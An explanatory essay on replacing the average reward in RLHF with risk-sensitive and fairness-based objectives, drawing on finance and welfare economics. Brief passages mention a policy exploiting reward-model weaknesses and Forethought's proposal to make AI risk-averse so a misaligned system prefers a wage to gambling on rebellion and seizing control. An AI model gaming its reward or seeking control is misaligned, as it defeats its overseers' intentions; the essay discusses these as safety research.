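# Optimising variance, tails and differences between people instead of the average in AI alignment

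## What alignment training averages, and what could replace the average

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. The central method for aligning large language models, the programs behind chatbots, is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses to the same prompt, and a second model learns from those comparisons to give any response a numerical score. Further training then makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring responses.

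That last step maximises an expected score, which is an average over everything that varies, including who is asking, what they ask and which response the model generates. A model can score well on average while giving a few people dreadful answers, or while answering the same question dangerously one time in ten. Researchers have therefore proposed training goals that take into account more than the mean score. These goals may depend on the spread of scores, the worst fraction of them (the tail) or the group of people with the lowest scores. They are called distributional objectives, and the usual goal is called the average objective. Most of the mathematics predates language models and comes from finance, where banks have to measure rare large losses, and from welfare economics, which weighs one person's gain against another's loss.

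### The three stages of training

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the procedure for InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) still presents that procedure's three stages as the standard framework.

The procedure starts with supervised fine-tuning. Contractors write good answers to sample prompts (about 13,000 prompts for InstructGPT), and the model learns to imitate them. The resulting language model is a policy, meaning a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. Later training starts from this policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and uses it as a reference point.

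Developers then build the reward model. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons. To turn comparisons into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 under which the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

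$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma(d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}},\qquad d=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A response that scores one point higher has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible under the reward model $r$ by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over all pairs of a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$.

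Comparisons determine how much better one response to a prompt is than another, but they leave the zero point of each prompt's scores open, which causes trouble later. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*, adding the same amount $f(x)$ to the score of every response to a prompt $x$ changes none of the probabilities.

In the third stage a reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation, adjusts the policy to maximise

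$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_y[r(x,y)]-\tau K(x)\Big]$$

where $x$ ranges over prompts and $y$ over the policy's responses to $x$. $K(x)$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the new policy from the reference policy on that prompt, which is the expected value of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ under the new policy. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the new policy favours responses that the reference policy would rarely give. The coefficient $\tau$ sets the price of moving away. Developers pay it because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement. Without the penalty, Liu and colleagues explain, the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of improving. The open zero point does no harm to this objective, since $f(x)$ adds the same constant to $J$ for every policy.

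Direct preference optimisation relies on the best policy for $J$ having a closed form. Developers can therefore write the score of a response as $\tau \log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$ plus a term that cancels in any comparison of two responses to the same prompt. They can then fit the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning, while still aiming at $J$.

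### Five averages in one number

The formula for $J$ shows two expectations, over prompts and over responses. Three more averages sit inside the reward $r$.

The average over prompts weights each kind of request by how often people send it. InstructGPT's third stage drew random customer prompts from a set of about 31,000. Ouyang and colleagues capped each user at 200 prompts but did not give more weight to prompts where more was at stake. Their data as a whole was over 96% English. If one kind of request makes up one prompt in ten thousand, and answers to it get worse by ten points, the mean falls by only 0.001 points.

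A policy is random, so the same prompt can produce a good response one time and a bad one the next. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) observes that good responses offset bad ones in the expected reward. Many current algorithms sample several responses to each prompt and compare each one's score with the rest, as *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) describes for group relative policy optimisation. The algorithm uses this comparison to decide which responses to make more likely, but the comparison does not put extra weight on the worst ones.

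People's preferences enter alignment training through comparisons between responses. InstructGPT pooled the judgements of about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and its loss function ignores who made each choice. If 60% of comparisons favour one response and 40% the other, the best-fitting score difference is $\log(0.6/0.4)\approx 0.41$. This difference is the same whether each person chooses the first response 60% of the time or a fixed 40% of people firmly prefer the other. It therefore combines random error with heterogeneity (systematic differences between people's preferences), and it need not equal the average of what people want.

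Developers usually train one reward model and use it, so any average over reward models is only implicit. Other labellers would have produced a different model. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted 72.4% of the choices of the labellers they had learned from and 69.6% of the choices of the group left out. A developer could train several reward models and average their scores, which would at least make the averaging explicit.

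The last average is taken across separate objectives. Many systems now have one reward each for correctness, formatting and safety. According to *SAW* (2026), standard practice is to add these rewards with fixed weights. With equal weights, a response that scores 9 for correctness and 1 for safety gets the same total as one that scores 5 for both. *RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026), a paper from Apple, calls this constraint neglect.

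Written out in full, with $i$ for people, $m$ for reward models and $k$ for objectives, the quantity under the average objective would be

$$\mathbb{E}_{i}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{m}\Big[\textstyle\sum_k w_k\, r_{i,k}^{(m)}(x,y)\Big]$$

The five averages can be taken in any order without changing the result, which is why they collapse so easily into one score. The order starts to matter when something other than a mean replaces any one of them. "Optimise the tail" is then incomplete until somebody specifies whether the tail consists of people, prompts, responses, reward models or objectives.

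### Three policies under a dozen rules

Suppose three policies each have ten equally weighted scores. Policy A has ten 6s, B has eight 9s and two 1s, and C has nine 7s and one 5. The means are 6, 7.4 and 6.8, so B ranks first under the average objective. Let $R$ be the score and $F$ its cumulative distribution function, so $F(x)$ is the share of scores at or below $x$.

**Variance** is $\mathrm{Var}(R)=\mathbb{E}[(R-\mathbb{E}R)^2]$, and the standard deviation is its square root. The variances for A, B and C are 0, 10.24 and 0.36. Minimising variance alone is useless as a goal, because ten 2s would do as well as ten 6s, so proposals subtract a multiple of the variance or standard deviation from the mean. The mean minus half the standard deviation gives 6, 5.8 and 6.5, which puts C first. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026)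 uses the mean minus half the variance, which gives 6, 2.28 and 6.62. Both measures penalise unusually high scores as well as unusually low ones. If one of A's 6s rose to 10, the mean would rise to 6.4, but the mean minus half the standard deviation would fall from 6 to 5.8, even though no score had fallen.

A **quantile** is the score at one point in the ranking. The $q$-quantile is $Q(q)=\inf\{x: F(x)\ge q\}$, the lowest score at or below which at least a fraction $q$ of the scores lie. In finance, the matching loss is called value at risk. At 10% the quantiles are 6, 1 and 5. At 25% they are 6, 9 and 7, and B's would still be 9 if its two 1s were minus one hundred. *Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) criticises this insensitivity and argues for averaging everything beyond the threshold instead.

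Their measure, now usually called **conditional value at risk** (CVaR), is the mean of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of scores:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha Q(q)\,dq$$

(Acerbi and Tasche measured losses, so their formula carries a minus sign.) Which of A, B and C ranks first depends on $\alpha$. A leads below 20%, C between 20% and 70%, and B above 70%. At exactly 20%, A and C tie at 6. Chaudhary and colleagues define CVaR as the mean of all scores at or below the quantile, a common shortcut that gives the wrong value when scores tie. For C at 20%, the quantile is 7 and all ten scores are at or below it, so the shortcut gives 6.8, although the worst fifth averages 6. Ties are rare among a reward model's decimal scores, but pass-or-fail criteria produce them constantly.

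CVaR weights the worst fraction evenly and ignores the rest. **Spectral risk measures**, which Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, introduced, allow any weighting that never increases from worse scores to better ones:

$$\int_0^1 Q(q)\,\phi(q)\,dq,\qquad \phi\ge 0 \text{ and non-increasing},\quad \int_0^1\phi(q)\,dq=1$$

With a flat $\phi$, the measure equals the mean. Weights of 10/55, 9/55 and so on down to 1/55, from the worst score to the best, give 6, 6.24 and 6.64. Every such measure is coherent, which means it meets four conditions: higher scores never lower the value, adding a constant to every score adds the same constant to the value, scaling every score scales the value by the same factor, and pooling two positions never makes them riskier than they were apart, a condition that quantiles fail.

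**Entropic risk** takes another route and bends the scores themselves:

$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta R}\big]$$

Entropic risk becomes the mean as $\beta$ shrinks to zero and approaches the worst case as $\beta$ grows, as *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) notes. For small $\beta$ it is close to the mean minus $\beta/2$ times the variance. The formula gives each score a marginal weight proportional to $e^{-\beta R}$. At $\beta=0.5$ the two 1s under B get 93% of the weight, compared with 20% under the mean. B ranks first for $\beta$ up to about 0.1, C from there to $\log 9\approx 2.2$, and A above that. Entropic risk comes from expected utility theory, but *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that it is not coherent. The reason is that doubling every score has the same effect on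 the ranking as doubling $\beta$, so a value of $\beta$ means nothing without the units of the reward.

Somebody has to choose $\alpha$, $\phi$ or $\beta$. **Stochastic dominance** avoids the choice by demanding improvement everywhere. In the first-order form, $X$ dominates $Y$ if

$$Q_X(q)\ge Q_Y(q)\quad\text{for every } q\in[0,1]$$

This test leaves many pairs unranked, including every pair among A, B and C. C beats A at nine of the ten positions but loses at the bottom one. B loses to both A and C at the bottom two positions and beats them at the other eight. If C's 5 at the bottom were a 6, C would dominate A. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the test by adding up the gaps, $\int_0^1 (Q_Y(q)-Q_X(q))_+\,dq$, where the plus sign keeps only the positions at which $X$ falls short of $Y$. By this measure, C falls short of A by 0.1, and A falls short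 of C by 0.9.

Welfare economics supplies the other rules, written for people instead of outcomes. A **max-min objective** maximises the expected score of the group with the lowest one, $\max_\pi \min_g \mathbb{E}_\pi[R\mid g]$. With one person in each group the minimum scores are 6, 1 and 5, and A comes first. The **geometric mean**, or Nash welfare, is $(\prod_i u_i)^{1/N}$ for positive scores $u_1,\dots,u_N$. It gives 6, 5.80 and 6.77. Both rules belong to the **power mean** family, as Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, set it out:

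$$M_p(u)=\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N u_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

The power mean is the ordinary mean at $p=1$, the geometric mean in the limit $p\to 0$, and the minimum as $p\to-\infty$. B has the highest power mean for $p$ above roughly 0.5, C from there down to about −12, and A below that. Montero and colleagues show that the logarithm of a power mean of $e^{R}$, with $p=-\beta$, is exactly the entropic risk formula.

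| Rule | A | B | C | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6 | 7.4 | 6.8 | B |
| Mean minus half the standard deviation | 6 | 5.8 | 6.5 | C |
| 10% quantile | 6 | 1 | 5 | A |
| 25% quantile | 6 | 9 | 7 | B |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 6 | 1 | 5 | A |
| CVaR, worst 30% | 6 | 3.67 | 6.33 | C |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.5 | 6 | 4.08 | 6.68 | C |
| Spectral, weights falling evenly | 6 | 6.24 | 6.64 | C |
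| Geometric mean | 6 | 5.80 | 6.77 | C |
| Power mean, p = −1 | 6 | 3.46 | 6.73 | C |
| Minimum (max-min) | 6 | 1 | 5 | A |
| First-order stochastic dominance | – | – | – | no ranking |

The table takes the scores at face value, but scores fitted to comparisons have no fixed zero point. Adding ten to every score changes the geometric means to 16, 17.0 and 16.8, so B overtakes C, although no comparison between responses has changed. Variance, CVaR and entropic risk still rank the policies the same way after a shift common to all scores. But the zero point can be set separately for each prompt, and if the ten scores belong to ten different prompts, adding a constant to one prompt's scores can move that prompt out of the tail. Of the rules in the table, only the mean always ranks policies the same way after a shift to a single prompt.

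### Ten people, or one person ten times

Suppose first that the ten scores belong to ten people. Moving from C to B then gives eight people two points more each. If one of the other two is the person who had 5, those two lose ten points between them. The total rises by six, but nobody can transfer points from the winners to the losers, so whoever chooses the rule is deciding how much one person's loss counts against another's gain. Keeping the average also involves that decision. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (Rosenfeld and Xu, 2026) treats even equal weights as a position on how value should be distributed, and assigns the choice of weights to a "social planner", a real or imagined body that represents society's preferences.

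If the ten scores are ten runs for one person, the same person gets both the 9s and the 1s. B is then unfair to no one, though it may be imprudent. It looks like a gamble that a sensible user might accept, and the user could reasonably set $\beta$ or $\alpha$. Whether the gamble is sensible depends on whether good runs can make up for bad ones. A poor restaurant recommendation spoils one evening, and eight good recommendations outweigh two poor ones. A wrong drug dose may kill the user, and then no later run can make up for it.

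The two readings are easy to confuse because the same formula can express both. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) combines people's rewards with $\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i e^{\alpha r_i}\big)$. With $\alpha=-\beta$ this is entropic risk, but the parameter now expresses priority for the worse-off rather than dislike of gambles. A well-known 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, cited in *The Sign Estimator* (2025), connects the two readings by deriving the sum of people's utilities from axioms about rational choice under risk.

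A deployed model has many users and many runs for each of them, so the two readings have to be combined, and the order of operations can change which policy scores higher. For example, one policy gives one of two users 9 and the other 1 on each run, with a fair coin deciding who gets which, while a second policy always gives both users 4. If we average over runs first, each user expects 5 from the coin-flip policy, so its minimum across users is 5 and it beats the second policy's 4. If we take the minimum within each run first, the coin-flip policy scores 1 every time and loses. Kim and colleagues describe averaging first as the better fit when a policy runs many times and rewards accumulate, and averaging last as the better fit when a single run matters.

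The max-min objective averages the scores within each group before comparing groups. Suppose policy B gives every group of users an 80% chance of a 9 and a 20% chance of a 1. Each group's expected score is then 7.4, and max-min ranks B first, though it ranked B last when the scores belonged to ten people. Protecting the worst-off group and preventing rare disasters are separate goals, and an objective that achieves one may do nothing for the other.

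### Risk, and doubt about the reward model

The ten scores could also come from ten reward models judging a single response. In B, eight models would then give the response a 9 and two would give it a 1. The response has a fixed quality, so at least some of the models are wrong about it.

Risk is the variation in a policy's responses when the reward model is trusted, and a developer can measure it with enough samples. More samples from the policy do not reduce uncertainty about the reward model. That takes more comparisons, better labels or other labellers.

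One can still apply the same formulas. *Counterfactual Explanations for Model Ensembles Using Entropic Risk Measures* (2025), which is not about reward models, proves that for a set of models judging the same case, a constraint on entropic risk becomes a constraint on the worst model as the risk parameter grows. Applied to rewards, this means that with a large $\beta$ the most pessimistic reward model determines the result, which is useful if its low score reflects a real problem but wasteful if the score is merely noisy. Montero and colleagues ran a similar test across objectives by corrupting one of the criteria in a medical training set with random label noise at a rate of one half, which leaves a yes-or-no label with no information. A strict minimum gave the corrupted criterion 2.1 times an equal share of the weight, and their softer, entropic version gave it 1.2 times.

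The opposite mistake, which is harder to see, is to compute a tail objective with a single reward model and treat its scores as correct. If that model gives a harmful response a 9 and at least a tenth of all responses score lower, CVaR at 10% leaves the harmful response out of the tail.

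## The case for maximising the average

Policy B, with its eight 9s and two 1s, has the highest mean, but a defender of maximising the average can blame that ranking on the scores rather than the objective. If a 9 stands for a pleasant answer and a 1 for a lethal one, a gap of eight points is far too small. If the lethal answers are scored at −100 instead, B's mean falls from 7.4 to −12.8, and B ranks last without any special treatment of the tail of responses.

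### Caution inside the scores

This answer treats a score as a utility in the sense of expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived from axioms in the 1940s. Such utilities represent a person's choices between gambles. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains the construction with fruit. The best outcome, a banana, has a utility of 1, and the worst, a coconut, has a utility of 0. The utility of a strawberry is the probability $s$ at which the person is indifferent between a strawberry for certain and a gamble that yields a banana with probability $s$ and a coconut otherwise. Someone who dreads coconuts will need a high $s$, say 0.9, to be indifferent, so the strawberry's score already reflects that dread.

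If a person's preferences satisfy four axioms, the mean of these utilities ranks every gamble as the person does. Completeness means that the person can compare any two gambles. Transitivity means that if they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. Continuity means that no outcome is so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else. Independence, which nearly all the arguments are about, means that mixing two gambles with the same chance of a third never changes which of the two they prefer.

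Under this theory, an agent that maximises average utility can be very cautious. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to value money and computing power by the formula $u(w)=1-e^{-\alpha w}$, whose curve is concave, so it flattens as wealth $w$ grows. With $\alpha=0.01$, \$40 has a utility of 0.330 and \$100 has 0.632. An even chance of \$100 or nothing therefore has an expected utility of 0.316, so the agent prefers a sure \$40, although the gamble pays \$50 on average. It would prefer any sure sum above about \$38 to the gamble.

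If we penalise risk again by subtracting half the standard deviation of those utilities from their mean, the gamble's value drops from 0.316 to 0.158, which is the utility of about \$17. But the agent's choices imply that the gamble is worth \$38 to it. The penalised value is too low because it counts the same caution twice.

Forethought, a research organisation, proposes this caution as a safeguard, because an AI system with bad goals might then prefer a small, reliable wage to a gamble on seizing control. With $\alpha=0.01$, a system that believed its rebellion had a 50% chance of success and its employers had a 51% chance of keeping their promise would cooperate for about \$394. The proposal concerns resources that the AI controls, not scores for its answers, but it illustrates how cautious a system can be while still maximising an ordinary expectation.

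Entropic risk ranks policies in the same order as the average of $1-e^{-\beta R}$, which is Forethought's formula with rewards in place of dollars. A defender of the average can therefore accept entropic risk as a correction to how rewards are scored and still maximise an average.

CVaR does not fit inside expected utility in this way. At $\alpha=50\%$, CVaR ranks a certain 5 above an even chance of 4 or 100, because the worse half of the gamble is 4. If each option is then given a 50% chance of becoming 0, CVaR is 0 for both, so the strict preference becomes a tie, which violates the independence axiom.

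### Buchak's alternative

Some philosophers think independence asks too much. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility lets a person care about how a gamble spreads its outcomes as well as about the outcomes themselves. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, give the formula for a gamble with outcomes $z_1,\dots,z_m$, ordered from worst to best, with probabilities $P_1,\dots,P_m$:

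$$u(z_1)+\sum_{j=2}^{m}\big[u(z_j)-u(z_{j-1})\big]\;r\Big(\sum_{i=j}^{m}P_i\Big)$$

Risk-weighted expected utility starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function $r$ of the chance of doing at least that well. With $r(p)=p$, this is ordinary expected utility. With $r(p)=p^2$, an even chance of \$100 or nothing is worth \$25, even to someone who values every dollar equally. According to Easwaran's *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (2026), the theory is distinctive because an outcome's weight depends on both its own probability and the probability of getting something strictly better.

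If we treat reward scores as utilities, the spectral risk measures are this formula with a convex $r$. CVaR is the case where $r$ stays at zero until $p$ reaches $1-\alpha$ and then rises linearly to 1. Anyone who trains on CVaR therefore sides with Buchak in an existing dispute about rational choice.

The best-known evidence for Buchak's view is a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised. Most people would rather have an acceptable prize for certain than an 89% chance of it, a 10% chance of a much better prize and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of the better prize to an 11% chance of the acceptable one. No utilities fit both choices, because the first requires $0.11\,u(\text{OK})$ to exceed $0.10\,u(\text{good})+0.01\,u(\text{nothing})$ and the second requires the reverse. Buchak's formula fits both, for instance with $r(p)=p^2$ and utilities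 of 0, 1 and 2. A review of her book *Risk and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists three responses: give up expected utility theory, call the choices irrational, or redescribe the outcomes so that getting nothing after passing up a sure prize counts as worse than just getting nothing. Buchak takes the first, and defenders of the average have to take one of the other two.

The charge of double counting fails against Buchak's view because her utilities measure only how good the outcomes are, and the remaining caution goes into the risk function $r$. The charge does work against someone who accepts the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, reads utilities off choices between gambles and then subtracts a penalty for risk. To answer Buchak, a defender of maximising the average needs an argument for the independence axiom itself. The usual argument is that a possibility common to both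 options cannot be a reason to choose between them.

### One sum for many people

The arguments so far don't cover how a developer should weigh one user's gain against another's loss. John Harsanyi supplied an argument in two papers, published in 1953 and 1955, that went against the prevailing view in his field, according to Mongin and Pivato's *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty* (2018). His 1955 theorem has three premises. The first two are that each person's evaluation of gambles satisfies the axioms of expected utility, and that the evaluation made on society's behalf does too. The third is the ex-ante Pareto principle, which compares gambles before anyone knows how they turn out. If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Together, the premises imply that overall value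 is a weighted sum of individual utilities.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof needs little more than two coin tosses. Set the utility of the worst outcome at 0 for both Ann and Bob, and let $V(a,b)$ be the social utility when Ann gets $a$ and Bob gets $b$, with $V(0,0)=0$. In one gamble, heads gives both of them something good and tails gives both their worst outcome. In the other, heads gives Ann her good outcome and Bob his worst, and tails does the reverse. Ann has the same even chance in both gambles, and so does Bob, so the Pareto principle makes the gambles equally good:

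$$\tfrac12 V(a,b)+\tfrac12 V(0,0)=\tfrac12 V(a,0)+\tfrac12 V(0,b)$$

Hence $V(a,b)=V(a,0)+V(0,b)$. When only Ann's outcome varies, society must rank gambles as she does, so $V(a,0)$ is a constant times $a$. The same holds for Bob, which gives $V(a,b)=w_A a+w_B b$. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. To make them equal, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being.

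Anyone who rejects the sum has to give up a premise, and numbers make the price visible. Recall that taking the minimum within each run rejects the coin-flip policy, with its 9 for one user and 1 for the other, in favour of a steady 4 for both. If the scores are utilities, both users would rather have the coin flip, from which each expects 5. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* turns this into a warning for AI design: a system that aggregates preferences in any other way can make choices that are bad for every member of the population. (CEV, coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that AI should act on what people would want if they knew more.)

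The max-min objective in its usual form avoids that objection because it compares expected scores, but it violates independence. A policy that always gives Ann 9 and Bob 1 has a max-min value of 1, and so does a policy that always does the reverse. Tossing a coin to choose between them gives each person an expected score of 5, so the mixture has a value of 5. Under expected utility, a mixture of two equally good options can never be better than both.

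### Should the planner toss a coin?

The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that a planner should sometimes care about how fairly chances are shared, as well as about the sum of people's utilities. Bradley and Stefánsson illustrate his objection with one donated kidney and two patients who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. Many people think the planner ought to hold a fair lottery. But a lottery doesn't increase the sum of utilities, because one patient gets the kidney and the other doesn't, whoever wins.

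John Broome replies that the outcomes should be described more fully. Losing a fair lottery differs from never having a chance, and if unfairness harms the person who suffers it, that harm should count in the person's utility. The sum then favours the lottery. Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in this but doubt that it settles how to redescribe the outcomes without contradiction. This reply is hard to apply to a language model in practice, because a reward model that scores one response at a time has no information about whether another user had a fair chance of a good one.

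Individual risk aversion complicates Diamond's case further. If both patients follow Buchak's formula with $r(p)=p^2$, each values a half chance of the kidney at a quarter of the kidney's value. The lottery's total value is then half that of giving the kidney to one patient outright. Bradley and Stefánsson show that when people share one attitude to risk, a planner who respects the ex-ante Pareto principle prefers the lottery only if the planner is more averse to inequality than the individuals are to risk.

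Other critics keep expected utility for society but drop the Pareto principle for gambles. In *Assessing risky social decisions* (2006), Fleurbaey defends evaluating each final outcome first and then taking expectations. One version replaces each outcome with its equal-equivalent, the level that would be just as good if everybody had it. Someone who judges a split of 9 and 1 to be no better than 3 each would choose 4 each over the coin-flip policy, even though the coin flip is in both users' interests before the toss. The justification is that the planner already knows every toss will leave one person at 1.

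Amartya Sen objected to the interpretation of Harsanyi's sum rather than to the premises. Harsanyi's utilities come from choices between gambles, and they need not be proportional to well-being. Suppose utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each have a total utility of 4.47, while one person with 10 and another with none have a total of 3.16, so the sum of utilities favours equality even though total well-being is the same. Maximising this sum gives priority to the worse-off, and it is as consistent with Harsanyi's theorem as maximising average well-being.

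Someone whose utility is the square root of their well-being also turns down a fair double-or-quits bet on that well-being. Under the theorem, society's aversion to inequality has to match individuals' aversion to risk. Once Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add impartiality, Ann's and Bob's utilities must be the same function of well-being apart from a constant, so everyone must have the same attitude to risk. They find this incredible, but suggest that if everyone must share one attitude, risk neutrality is the natural candidate because it is symmetrical. Real users differ in their attitudes to risk, and symmetry is a weak reason to overrule them.

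In *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories*, Hosoya (2023) reaches a similar suspicion by comparing Harsanyi's theorem with a later one, which derives a weighted sum from how strongly people rate improvements, without any gambles. If both theorems hold in the same society, the utility inferred from each person's choices between gambles must match the utility inferred from their ratings of improvements, even though the two sets of axioms appear unrelated. Hosoya concludes that at least one of Harsanyi's axioms is much stronger than it looks.

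### One user and a million conversations

A developer can defend maximising the average without settling any of this, by pointing to the number of decisions involved. The philosopher Thoma sets out this argument and its drawback in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*. An automated rescue centre can send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The second option saves 1.5 lives on average, but Thoma expects many people to choose the first and sees nothing irrational or immoral in doing so. Choosing the first seems even more defensible if the chance of saving three is 34%, although the second option still saves 1.02 lives on average.

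If someone sets one rule for a hundred such independent cases, always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people. Always gambling saves 150 on average, with a chance below 0.5% of saving fewer than 100, so the cautious rule will almost certainly save fewer people.

Thoma's second case involves a self-driving car. Staying in lane has a 0.3% chance of killing one pedestrian, and changing lanes has a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. Some drivers would stay in lane to rule out killing two people. Over 100,000 independent repetitions, staying in lane kills 300 people on average and changing lanes kills 200. The chance that changing lanes kills more than 250 is only about 0.7%.

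The right choice for the machine therefore depends on whose decision it is making. Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem. An artificial agent may stand in for a low-level agent, such as the car's owner, who would otherwise have faced the single choice, or for a high-level agent, such as a designer or regulator, who sets the behaviour of many machines together. On the low-level view, the machine should reflect the reasonable caution of the person it serves. Designers could let users set their own level of risk or, when they do not know a user's attitude, adopt the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. On the high-level view, the machine should be neutral about risk in each case.

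Thoma finds serious drawbacks to both approaches. Individual settings respect reasonable disagreement, and they seem fair if owners have to answer for what their machines do, but they almost certainly lead to worse total outcomes. Neutrality avoids that loss and fits the position of designers, who face the whole set of choices. But it also gives companies or governments control over decisions that individuals used to make, and its machines sometimes save nobody when they could have saved someone for sure. Designers cannot avoid the choice by declaring both parties responsible, because the two rules are incompatible and someone still has to pick one.

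Alignment training currently works at the aggregate level, with one developer training one policy for millions of people. That developer would have to add any per-user risk setting. Having so many users makes the total outcome predictable, but it doesn't help the people who get bad answers. If the same people keep getting them, their individual risks never average out.

The argument also needs the cases to be independent, as Thoma stipulates. If $n$ cases each have variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is

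$$\sigma^2\Big(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\Big)$$

If the cases are uncorrelated, the standard deviation of their average shrinks towards zero as the number of cases, $n$, grows. If every pair has a correlation of 0.01, it never falls below a tenth of the standard deviation of a single case. Copies of a language model share the same weights, so they all have the same flaws. Suppose a million conversations each have an independent 0.1% chance of going badly wrong. The developer can expect about 1,000 failures, give or take a few dozen. If instead there is a 0.1% chance that a hidden flaw ruins every conversation, the expected number is still 1,000, but the actual number will be either zero or a million.

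Maximising the average treats scattered failures and simultaneous failures alike if the expected number is the same. A defender may accept this if a million failures are exactly a million times as bad as one. But if a simultaneous collapse is worse than that, because hospitals or banks lose every fallback at once, the right utility is a concave function of the total across conversations, and no score for a single conversation can capture it.

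### Reward scores are not utilities

InstructGPT's labellers compared finished responses. They never chose between gambles, so the scores don't contain the caution about risk that the double-counting argument assumes. The Bradley-Terry model converts how often labellers prefer one response to another into a distance between the two scores. If a clumsy poem loses to a good one in 99% of comparisons, and a lethal dose loses to a safe one in 99% of comparisons, each bad response ends up $\log 99\approx 4.6$ points below its rival. The labellers may have been equally sure about both, but recommending a lethal dose is a vastly worse mistake than writing a clumsy poem.

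*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the model of human choice behind this practice, in which the probability of choosing an option grows exponentially with its expected utility multiplied by a parameter for how consistently people choose. Comparisons determine only the product of the two, so a labeller who chooses more consistently is indistinguishable from one who cares more. Asking labellers about gambles would add the missing information, but imperfectly, because people systematically depart from expected utility theory. The paper lists loss aversion and the misjudging of high and low probabilities among these departures.

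None of this automatically favours a distributional objective, which has to use the same scores. Each prompt's scores have an arbitrary zero point, which is harmless when maximising the mean but distorts the average of $1-e^{-\beta R}$. At $\beta=0.5$, adding five points to every score on one prompt shrinks that prompt's influence on training by a factor of twelve. As long as the scores are this arbitrary, there is a practical case for the mean that doesn't depend on utility theory.

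Besides objecting to the scale, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject expected utility as a requirement of rationality and doubt that one number can represent values that a person has never traded off against each other. They argue that an aggregate of different people's stated preferences may fail to track either welfare or what is morally acceptable, and that it doesn't suit people's varied uses for AI or their differing interests. They would align each system with standards that suit its social role and are agreed among the people it affects. Their objections would also apply to CVaR and max-min, which also condense preference scores into something to maximise. Under their proposal, a developer would still have the hard job of turning agreed standards into a training signal, and if that signal were a score, would again have to choose between optimising its mean across responses and its tail.

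### What a reward function cannot express

A developer who accepts that some caution is missing might hope to add it by rewriting the reward and leaving the training algorithm alone. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that this is often impossible. A Markovian reward $R(s,a)$ depends only on the current state $s$ and action $a$, and the return of a sequence of steps is the discounted sum $G=\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)$, in which $\gamma$ shrinks later rewards. They ask whether, given a reward $R_1$, some other reward $R_2$ could have a return $G_2=f(G_1)$ for a concave $f$. By their theorem, if $\gamma\ge 0.5$ and the two rewards put all possible sequences in the same order, then

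$$G_1=b\,G_2+a,\qquad b>0$$

Only the unit and zero point can change. This excludes the exponential, power, logarithmic and quadratic utilities that economists use for risk aversion. Intuitively, a cautious agent may need to know how much reward it has already collected before deciding whether to gamble, and a Markovian reward does not record that amount.

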